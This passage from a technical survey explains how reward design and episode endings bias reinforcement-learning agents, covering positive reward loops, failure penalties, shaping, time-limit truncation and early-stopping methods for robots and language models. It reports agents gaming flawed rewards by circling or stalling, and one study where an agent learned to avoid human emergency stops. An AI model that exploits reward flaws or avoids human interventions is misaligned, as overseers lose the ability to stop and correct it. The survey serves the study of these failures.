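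This generosity is harmful if the agent treats the feedback as an ordinary reward in a task that ends at a goal. In most such tasks the agent can return to a state it has already visited, for example by walking in a circle. If the rewards around such a loop add up to more than 0, repeating it forever has infinite value at γ = 1. The reward for reaching the goal is finite, however strongly the trainer approves, so the optimal policy never reaches the goal. Knox and Stone call this the *positive circuits* problem. Discounting makes the loop's value finite, but it can still be higher than the value of reaching the goal. At γ = 0.99, a loop that averages 0.5 per step is worth about 50.

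For the hill-climbing car, the researchers modeled the feedback of each of 19 trainers and trained an agent on each model for 4,000 episodes, with discount factors (γ) from 0 to 1. At γ = 1, all 19 models led to the worst possible result, in which the car never reached the top within 400 steps. At γ = 0.99, 18 of them did. The agents were still learning, since with every model the agent collected more predicted approval at γ = 1 than at γ = 0. The five agents that the researchers watched were all driving in circuits.

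These trainers had taught agents that considered only the next reward, and they might have behaved differently with agents that also considered later rewards. Knox and Stone therefore ran a second experiment in which 42 people each trained an agent with one of five discount factors (γ) in a grid of 30 cells. The agents reached the goal less often as γ rose. Some trainers adapted, and most of those whose agents had a γ of 0.99 or above gave more punishment than reward. Even so, 35 of the 42 fitted reward models contained at least one loop with a positive total reward.

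Setting γ to 0 removes the loops, but the agent then ignores future rewards, so the trainer has to teach every move. Making every reward negative would also remove the loops, but the researchers rejected that option because it assumes that every ending is a success. The same mistake leads an imitator to end an episode the wrong way.

In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) tested another fix, in which the agent returned to the start when it reached the goal and the task continued. Finishing therefore gave the agent access to more reward instead of cutting it off. Agents with γ = 0.99 now learned the route about as well as short-sighted ones. Of the 19 that mastered it, 18 could also reach the goal from each of ten cells off the route, and nine found a way around a new obstacle. No agent trained with γ below 0.9 got past the obstacle.

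The repair worked less well when the agent mainly updated its estimates for cells near its current position, as many practical algorithms do. The median time to first reach the goal rose from 70 steps to 250. Unvisited cells kept an estimated value of 0, while generous feedback gave visited cells higher estimates, so the agent tended to stay where it had already been.

### Small errors in rewards learned from preferences

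Loops cause subtler trouble when people compare clips of behaviour instead of pressing keys. The usual method assumes that people prefer the clip with the higher total reward. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* examines what happens if they instead prefer the clip with better decisions. Suppose every step gives a reward of −1, and one two-step clip moves towards the goal while another moves away from it. Both clips total −2, but most people would prefer the one that moves towards the goal.

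If people judge this way, the fitted function measures how much worse each action is than the best action in that state. The best action scores 0 and every other action scores less. If the function is exact, an agent that treats these scores as rewards still behaves correctly, because no loop can have a positive total.

Fitted functions contain small errors. Suppose the moves around a four-step loop should total zero. If each move scores 0.01 too high, every lap adds 0.04 to the agent's total, and without discounting the agent circles forever. If each scores 0.01 too low, every lap subtracts 0.04. When every loop in the task has a negative total, the agent must end the episode to stop its losses, even if the right behaviour is to keep going. An error too small to change the order of the actions in any state can therefore determine whether the agent ever stops.

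The researchers checked this in 1,080 runs on 90 small grid worlds, using computer-generated preferences. They compared agents that treated the fitted function as a reward with agents that took the highest-scoring action in each state. The two kinds of agent performed differently in 75 runs. In 73 of these, the sign of the best loop's total predicted which agent would do better, and in the other two, both agents were close to optimal.

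Adding clips that continue into the absorbing state, where every step earns 0, gives the fitted function a fixed reference point. This moved the best score in each state closer to 0, especially with more data, but not all the way. According to the paper, an arbitrary bias for or against ending often remains.

### Fixed lengths, moving offsets and rewards for progress

Many researchers avoid the problem by giving every episode the same length. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Chirra, Teoh and colleagues, 2025) does this for simulated robots, with 1,000 steps per episode. Fixed lengths make comparisons fairer, but the reward formulas remain just as biased, and the bias affects results again when somebody uses the method on a task that can end early.

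Chirra and colleagues could not use fixed-length episodes in three simplified Atari games, because doing so made the agents much worse. They used a language model to invent and combine reward formulas, starting from four standard ones that included the positive, negative and neutral rewards. In Space Invaders, one of the three games, the positive reward did best of the four. Lasting longer generally helps in that game, so this reward may have done best partly because it is positive. The search judged each formula by how closely the trained agent's behaviour matched the expert's, so it too could favour a formula whose bias suited the game.

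*Toward Efficient and Robust Behavior Models for Multi-Agent Driving Simulation* (2025) reports that the bias changes with the quality of the discriminator. A stronger discriminator recognises the agent's driving more reliably, which makes the average reward more negative. Because collisions and leaving the road end the episode, the agent then has less reason to avoid them. The researchers added an offset that shifts the average reward to a chosen target in each round of training. For example, if the average is −1.5 and the target is 0.1, the offset is 1.6. The offset stops the discriminator's accuracy from setting the living reward, but someone still has to choose the target.

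In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026), a person ends the episode by pressing an emergency stop. When the learning algorithm treated each stop as a terminal state, the agent learned to avoid stops above all else, even though the researchers had set the reward for them to zero, and its success rate at the task collapsed. Treating the stop as a truncation avoids this distortion.

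Preference learning still needs workarounds for episodes that never end. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) uses a discount factor of 0.999 in a delivery task because an agent with a poorly learned reward can avoid terminal states forever, which would make its return negative infinity without discounting. Discounting keeps the return finite, but the agent may still never end the episode.

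The same biases have turned up in language models trained with a reward for each step of a solution. *Stop Summation* (2025) describes a training method that penalised responses more the more steps they had, even when the total rewards were equal. The model eventually put its entire answer into a single step. *Promoting Efficient Reasoning with Verifiable Stepwise Reward* (2025) addresses the opposite problem, in which a reward that is never negative can't penalise useless steps. Its method instead rewards the change in accuracy from one step to the next. Most steps don't change accuracy and so receive no reward, which slows learning, so the method also gives a step partial credit for an improvement that follows soon after.

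*ViStep-RL* (2026), a paper on agents that work from images, proves when a reward for progress gives no net reward for going in circles. Let F(x, y) be the reward for moving from progress level x to level y. The total around every loop is 0 if and only if F(x, y) = h(y) − h(x) for some function h. If F has this form, the differences cancel around any loop. Conversely, if every loop totals 0, then so do the loops 0 → x → y → 0 and 0 → y → 0. Subtracting the second total from the first gives F(x, y) = F(0, y) − F(0, x), so h(x) can be F(0, x).

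A reward equal to the current level of progress fails this condition, because the agent earns it again at every step. Suppose the final answer counts for 20% of progress and the agent has ten steps. An agent that finds all the evidence in the first step and then never answers earns 0.8 ten times, or 8. One that progresses evenly and answers at the end earns 0.1 + 0.2 + … + 1, or 5.5.

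## Changes that stop ending or freezing from paying

The most direct way to discourage an agent from ending an episode in an undesirable way is to penalize that ending. Rewards for progress that cancel out over every loop stop the agent from gaining by going in circles, but they don't make the undesirable ending less attractive.

### How large a failure penalty has to be

In the corridor with a living penalty of 1 per step, walking to the goal returns −5 and walking into the pit returns −2. A penalty of P for the pit lowers the second figure to −2 − P, so the agent prefers the goal only if P is above 3. The pit saves 13 steps and gives up a reward of 10, and the penalty has to cover the difference. In general, if the goal is worth R and lies d₂ steps away, the bad exit lies d₁ steps away and each step loses c, the condition is

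P > c(d₂ − d₁) − R.

The minimum penalty therefore depends on where the agent starts. If the goal is 30 steps away, the minimum rises from 3 to 18, so a penalty tuned for starts near the goal may be too small for starts farther away.

With a discount factor γ < 1, losing c per step forever has a value of −c/(1 − γ). If c is the most the agent can lose per step, a failure penalty of c/(1 − γ) therefore makes failing at least as bad as any continuation. For c = 1 and γ = 0.99, the penalty is 100.

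A large penalty can deter an unskilled agent from trying to reach the goal. Suppose the route has a second pit with the same penalty P, and the agent falls into it after seven steps with probability f. Setting out then returns −5 − f(2 + P) on average, walking into the near pit returns −2 − P, and standing still until the time limit returns −100. Setting out is the best of the three only if P is large enough to make the near pit worse and small enough to make standing still worse.

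| Chance of falling on the way | P must be above | P must be below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | no limit |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 948 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 188 |
| 0.9 | 48 | 104 |
| 0.95 | 98 | 98 |

An agent that falls on 95% of its attempts has no reason to set out towards the goal, whatever the penalty. It first has to improve, for example by practising from starting points nearer the goal.

The upper limits are this high only because the living penalty, which made the near pit attractive, also makes standing still lose 1 per step. Without that penalty, standing still returns 0, and an agent that falls half the time stays put whenever P is above 10.

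A low failure rate is therefore weak evidence that a penalty is the right size. Honda and colleagues compared their self-taught racing cars with a conventional controller that plans a short way ahead using the same reward. On one simulated track the controller never crashed, because it stopped in front of walls. It would have ranked first on collision rate alone, but its average return was 7.6, against 139.7 for a learned policy that crashed in 3% of its test runs. They attribute the controller's poor result to its limited planning and neglect of tyre slip, not to the size of the penalty.

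### Bonuses for staying alive

A designer can also offset the living penalty by adding a bonus at every step. In the corridor, a bonus between about 0.23 and 1 makes reaching the goal the best choice, and a larger one makes the agent stall.

A bonus for each step affects which policy scores best only when episodes can differ in length. According to *Learning to Locomote* (2020), the standard Ant, Hopper, Walker2D and Humanoid tasks can end before the 1,000-step limit, while HalfCheetah always runs to the limit. In HalfCheetah, the bonus would add the same total to every policy's score, so their ranking would stay the same. In Hopper, where falling ends the episode, the bonus makes falling less attractive and standing still more attractive.

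To see how much more, suppose that hopping earns v per step on top of a bonus b but has a chance h of ending in a fall on each step, while standing earns only b and is perfectly safe. Without a time limit, hopping is worth (b + v)/(1 − γ(1 − h)) and standing is worth b/(1 − γ). Hopping is better when

h < v(1 − γ)/(bγ).

If v and b are both 1 and γ is 0.99, hopping is better if the robot falls less than about once in 99 steps. At γ = 0.999, it must fall less than once in 999 steps. Doubling the bonus halves the highest fall rate at which hopping is still better.

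This may help explain why the hopper stayed in place in the experiments of Pardo and colleagues. With no discounting and their limit of 300 steps, the same assumptions give a threshold of about one fall in 190 steps, and a robot early in training would fall more often than that. Pardo and colleagues point instead to the lack of a clock, which made similar states appear to have very different returns. Both causes could have contributed.

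### Shaping rewards and the last step

Penalties and bonuses change which policy is best, so the wrong size does harm. *Potential-based shaping* gives the agent extra guidance without changing the best policy. Ng, Harada and Russell introduced it in 1999 in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which might measure closeness to the goal. A move from s to s′ then earns an extra

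γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

They also prove that no other kind of added reward for moving between states is safe in every task. With γ = 1, the safe form is the one *ViStep-RL* derived for rewards that cancel around loops.

Over an episode of N steps, the extra rewards add up as follows:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

Each potential except the first and the last appears twice with opposite signs and cancels, leaving γ^N Φ(last) − Φ(first). The agent can affect only γ^N Φ(last), by choosing which ending to reach and how soon. The potential must therefore be 0 in every terminal state, or some endings gain a hidden bonus.

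Even a constant potential can change which policy is best if it isn't 0 in the terminal states. In the corridor with no living penalty, the agent correctly walks to the goal. But if Φ is 100 everywhere, including in the pit and at the goal, and γ = 0.99, every step earns an extra 0.99 × 100 − 100 = −1. This acts as a living penalty and makes the pit the best choice again. If Φ is instead 0 in the terminal states, the last step earns an extra −100 rather than −1. The discounted extra rewards then total −100 for every policy that ends the episode, so the goal stays best.

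Kobayashi claims, citing the 1999 paper, that subtracting a constant from every reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged. The same algebra shows why this is wrong. Subtracting 10 per step at γ = 0.99 is equivalent to shaping with a potential of 1,000 in every state, including terminal ones. Every fall therefore earns an implicit bonus of 1,000, discounted by the time it took to fall.

A nonzero final potential can also improve behaviour by accident. In the original corridor without discounting, let Φ be minus the distance to the goal, which is −15 at the start, −17 at the pit and 0 at the goal. Reaching the goal now gives a return of 10 and reaching the pit gives −4, so the agent goes to the goal. It does so only because the pit's potential acts as a failure penalty of 17. With the pit's potential set to 0, the goal gives 10 and the pit gives 13, so the pit has a return 3 higher, as before.

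Correct shaping therefore can't repair a reward under which the bad exit is optimal. It can help an agent like Jueng's, which settled for a pit because it had never found the better goal. It can also slow learning at first. In the example with a potential of 100, the last step into the goal gives a reward of 10 − 100 = −90, far below the agent's initial estimates of 0. The agent will favor the goal only after its estimates for the other states have fallen too.

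### Time limits and the value of what follows

The final potential should be 0 only at a real ending, not at a time limit that exists just to restart training. Pardo and colleagues use the same distinction to set the *target*, the number towards which the algorithm moves its estimate after each step. The target is the reward r at a real ending and r + γV otherwise, where V is the estimated value of the next state.

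Suppose a robot balances a pole perfectly and receives a reward of 1 per step, with γ = 0.99. Balancing forever is worth 100, so every target should be 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100. If training stops each episode after 300 steps and the algorithm treats the stop as an ending, the last target is only 1. The balanced pole looks the same on step 300 as on step 3, so an agent that can't observe the time averages the conflicting targets. Its estimate settles at about 75, or at about 34 if the limit is 50 steps. If the reward were −1 per step, the 300-step limit would make the estimate about −75, which is better than the true value of −100.

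The mistake can change behaviour as well as estimates. Pardo and colleagues built a grid where reaching one corner gives a reward of 50, reaching the opposite corner gives 20, and each move loses 1. Training episodes start from random cells and last at most three steps, so a third of the moves from cells that aren't next to a goal reach the limit. With γ = 0.99, an agent that treats the limit as an ending values such a cell at −1 plus 0.66 times the value of the best neighbouring cell, instead of 0.99 times.

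| Moves to the larger goal | Value if the limit counts as an ending | Value if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49 | 49 |
| 2 | 31.3 | 47.5 |
| 3 | 19.7 | 46.0 |
| 4 | 12.0 | 44.6 |

A cell next to the smaller goal is worth 19. An agent one move from the smaller goal and four from the larger would therefore go to the smaller one under the mistaken rule and the larger one under the correct rule. In the experiment, agents trained with the mistaken rule always went to the closest goal, while those trained with the correct rule went to the more rewarding one.

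With the correct rule, a simulated hopper trained on episodes of only 200 steps also learned to keep hopping for at least a million steps, or about two hours. *Learning to Locomote* found significant improvements from the rule too, especially in Ant and HalfCheetah, where robots reach the time limit more often.

Programmers can still handle truncation incorrectly. *rl-triton* (2026), which describes fast software for these calculations, notes that after a truncation the next value in the program's memory belongs to the following episode. The program therefore has to separately supply the value of the state where the episode stopped. If a programmer only deleted the marker for an ending, the agent would learn as though the time limit had carried it to a new starting position.

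Treating a real setback as a time limit causes the opposite problem. Honda and colleagues compared three ways of valuing what follows a collision. The usual way sets the value to zero. Their own method uses the value after recovery, discounted for the time lost. The third uses that value in full, as if recovery took no time.

| Value after a collision | Average return on three simulated tracks | Test runs that ended in a collision |
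|---|---|---|
| Zero | 53, 136, 162 | 70%, 87%, 73% |
| Full value after recovery | 11, 85, 53 | 100%, 100%, 100% |
| Value discounted for lost time | 140, 235, 221 | 3%, 30%, 33% |

With instant recovery, a crash loses the car nothing beyond the explicit penalty, and the cars drove recklessly.

The results in the third row aren't due to discounting alone, because that method also used *reward centering*, which subtracts a running average from every reward to keep the estimates stable. On two tracks, cars trained without centering scored slightly worse than those trained with zero, and on the third they scored much worse. Subtracting an average is harmless here because driving always resumes, but in a task with real endings it would change how much the agent gains by ending an episode.

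Another difficulty arises in teams, where the task may continue after one member's part has ended. Cohen, Teng and colleagues (2021), in *On the Use and Misuse of Absorbing States in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, call learning from what happens afterwards the *posthumous credit assignment* problem. If a robot uses the last of its battery to hold a door open and its teammates then earn a reward of 10, treating the value after the robot's shutdown as zero would train it not to hold the door again.

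The usual fix keeps the inactive agent in an absorbing state until the whole team finishes. The network that estimates the team's value then needs inputs for the largest possible team, and the program uses memory and computing time on inactive agents. Cohen and colleagues' alternative processes only the active agents but still credits the inactive ones with the team's later rewards. It did significantly better on tasks in which agents appear or disappear partway through.

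### A deliberately low value after endings

Kobayashi proposes a fix for designers who haven't noticed whether their rewards are mostly positive or mostly negative. The value after an episode ends is usually set to zero. That is too low when rewards are mostly positive, which only keeps the agent exploring, and too high when they are mostly negative, which makes the agent repeat its failures. His method therefore always underestimates this value.

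The method replaces the zero with the agent's own estimate for the state it has just reached, minus a correction that is never negative. At his settings and γ = 0.99, the correction is about an eighth of the sum of two gaps. The first is between the estimates for the last two states. The second is between the estimate for the state before the ending and r/(1 − γ), the return if the latest reward repeated forever. When nothing is changing, both gaps are close to zero, so the correction nearly disappears.

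Suppose a robot fails and receives a reward of −1, and its value estimate is −50 both before and after the failure. If the value after failure is set to zero, as is usual, the target is −1, so failing looks far better than carrying on. Using the estimate unchanged instead gives a target of −50.5, and Kobayashi's correction lowers this to about −56.7, so failing looks worse than carrying on.

On the double pendulum whose rewards he had shifted to be negative, the average scores over 12 seeds were as follows.

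| Value after an ending | First algorithm | Second algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 36 | 36 |
| The agent's own estimate | 61 | 6,443 |
| The estimate with the correction | 6,020 | 8,132 |

The unchanged estimate also failed in the trials with the real robot. The reward didn't include the motors' current, so a robot that treated the shutdown as an ordinary step couldn't learn to avoid drawing too much current, and it kept tripping the limit. Only the corrected version learned to swing, though three trials per method is weak evidence.

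The correction is in effect a failure penalty that adjusts to the agent's estimates, but it lowers the value of successful endings too. When a simulated arm had to reach a target under negative rewards, the first algorithm scored −11.4 with the correction and −8.6 with endings valued at zero. The correction also doesn't find the optimal policy for the reward as written, which may be to fall quickly. It works on the pendulum because it departs from that reward in the direction the designer wanted.

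### Penalties learned from past failures

Even a penalty of the right size may stop working over time. In Road Runner, Saunders and colleagues' agents kept dying although the penalty was larger than anything they could earn by replaying. Saunders and colleagues suspected catastrophic forgetting. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) addresses this problem. Many agents learn from a store of recent experience, and once an agent avoids a disaster, examples of it drop out of the store.

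Their method trains a second neural network, the *fear model*, to estimate the probability F that a state will lead to disaster within a set number of steps. Its training examples come from two stores, one of states that came shortly before a disaster and one of safe states. Half of every batch comes from each store, so examples of danger never become rare. The agent then subtracts λF from its target on every step, where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

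Because the penalty begins before the disaster, a smaller one may suffice. If the fear model correctly marks every state within two steps of the pit in the corridor, an agent that walks into the pit incurs λ twice, once on the way and once at the end, for a return of −2 − 2λ. Reaching the goal then gives a higher return when λ is above 1.5, whereas a penalty on the pit alone has to be above 3.

Lipton and colleagues counted every lost life as a disaster. In two toy problems, their agents learned to avoid disaster indefinitely, while ordinary agents kept returning to it as long as they kept learning. The Atari results were more mixed. The agents scored higher in Seaquest, improved most in Freeway, and scored higher and lost fewer lives in Asteroids.

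They also prove a limit on how much the penalty can reduce reward. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and an optimal policy spends at most a fraction ε of its time in dangerous states, the best policy under a perfect fear model earns at most λε less per step than the optimal policy. With λ = 0.5 and ε = 0.02, the limit is 0.01. The guarantee is weak for tasks in which good play stays close to danger. The fastest line around a racetrack runs beside the walls, and if the car spent 60% of its time there, the possible loss with the same λ would be 0.3 per step. The proof also covers only the best policy under the penalty, which a training run may not find.

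### Taking the action away

A designer can also remove the exit. If a wall blocks the pit, the corridor agent can only reach the goal for −5 or wander for −100, and no penalty needs tuning. The wall would not help if the agent earned +1 per step, because the problem then is that it never finishes. Removing an exit fixes only termination bias, and an agent without a pause button can still stall in other ways.

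Murphy declined to ban the START button in playfun. The program needed the button to begin a game, and its search could have stalled in other ways even without it. Banning an action can also remove its legitimate uses. For example, a Go program that can't pass has to keep placing stones after it runs out of useful moves, which may damage its own position.

In a simulator, the designer can let the episode continue after an action that would otherwise end it. In HalfCheetah, for example, the robot continues until the time limit even if it lands on its back. The agent can't gain by ending early because every episode is the same length, but it may spend hundreds of steps in a position from which it learns little. This option may not exist on a real robot, because somebody has to stop the motors before they overheat.

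### Stopping bad episodes on purpose

Some recent methods end unpromising episodes deliberately to save those wasted steps. Liu, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *The Courage to Stop*, compare an agent that always finishes its episodes to a person who sits through a bad film because the ticket is already paid for. Their method, LEAST, decides at every step whether to stop and restart:

1. It records the agent's estimated return at each step of its recent episodes and takes the median for each step number.
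2. It compares the current estimate with the median for the same step.
3. It adjusts the threshold according to how much the agent still has to learn. A large error in the current estimate suggests unfamiliar territory, so the method lets the episode run on for longer.
4. If the estimate is below the adjusted threshold, it stops the episode and starts another.

The method depends heavily on its third stage, because without that adjustment about half of recent episodes would fall below the median at any given step.

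LEAST improved learning speed and final scores for three standard algorithms on four simulated walking tasks, with five runs each, though it sometimes made the scores more variable. Starting it too soon lowered scores, presumably because the early estimates were too poor to judge an episode by. On the Ant task, the average score was 5,492 when LEAST began after 250,000 steps and 6,836 when it began after 750,000. Some agents also repeated the same bad behaviour right after a restart, so Liu and colleagues made the agent's actions more random whenever early stops became frequent.

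The agent doesn't decide when to stop, but it can learn which behaviour gets it stopped, so the value it assigns to the stopping point matters. The published algorithm stores a stopped step like any other and always includes the estimated value of the next state in the target. Read literally, it treats a stop as a truncation, which follows the rule of Pardo and colleagues. The paper doesn't discuss this choice.

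Assigning zero instead could have made the method fail. Suppose rewards are negative and the agent is in a dead end worth −50. If being stopped there counted as zero, the dead end would become one of the best places to go. With positive rewards, zero would make a stopped state look worse than it is, and the method would stop there even more readily. Bootstrapping avoids both problems, but it relies on an estimate the agent can rarely check, because the agent seldom sees what would have happened without the stop. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* adds a theoretical reason for counting a person's emergency stops as truncations. Its proofs assume that the environment's rules stay fixed, and adding a new kind of ending changes them.

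In *ESPO*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) make the opposite choice for language models learning to solve mathematics problems. Each word or word fragment the model writes is a step. The method stops an answer when the model has strayed too far from its own most probable choices, allowing more leeway when the estimated chance of success is high. A stopped answer counts as a failure, with a reward of −1 and no value for later steps.

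On problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, the larger of the two models scored 46.3%, compared with 45.3% under standard training, and generated 22% less text during training. Stopping answers at random at the same rate gave a score of 42.4%, so the choice of where to stop mattered. Without the penalty for a stopped answer, the model scored 43.7%.

Giving stopped answers −1 is safe only if they would have been wrong. On average, the method stopped 2.7% of the answers in each batch that would have turned out correct. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the rule also tends to miss confident mistakes, because a model that is sure of a wrong step doesn't stray from its preferred choices. If a finished wrong answer scores 0, a confident error is penalized less than a hesitant one, which could teach the model to stop exploring. Li and colleagues checked for this and found that the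 model's choices stayed more varied than under standard training.

Ending an episode at the wrong point also affects how much credit its early steps receive. *Reducing Belief Deviation in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning* (2025) tested this by taking successful attempts by a model that could take up to ten turns, cutting some of them off at the third turn, and recalculating the credit for the early steps. The more attempts were cut off, the less credit the early exploratory steps received, even though every attempt had succeeded.

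*Selective Rollout* (2026) assigns no value to a stopped attempt. It runs several attempts at the same task in parallel and stops the whole group if they become too similar to teach the agent much. It then leaves the group out of the learning update, because the reward of 0 at that point is not a real outcome. So the agent can't learn to seek or avoid such a stop, but it also learns nothing from the steps already taken.

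*Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of these methods, finds that only ESPO was compared with random stopping. Some of the benefit reported for the other methods it covers may come simply from running fewer steps.
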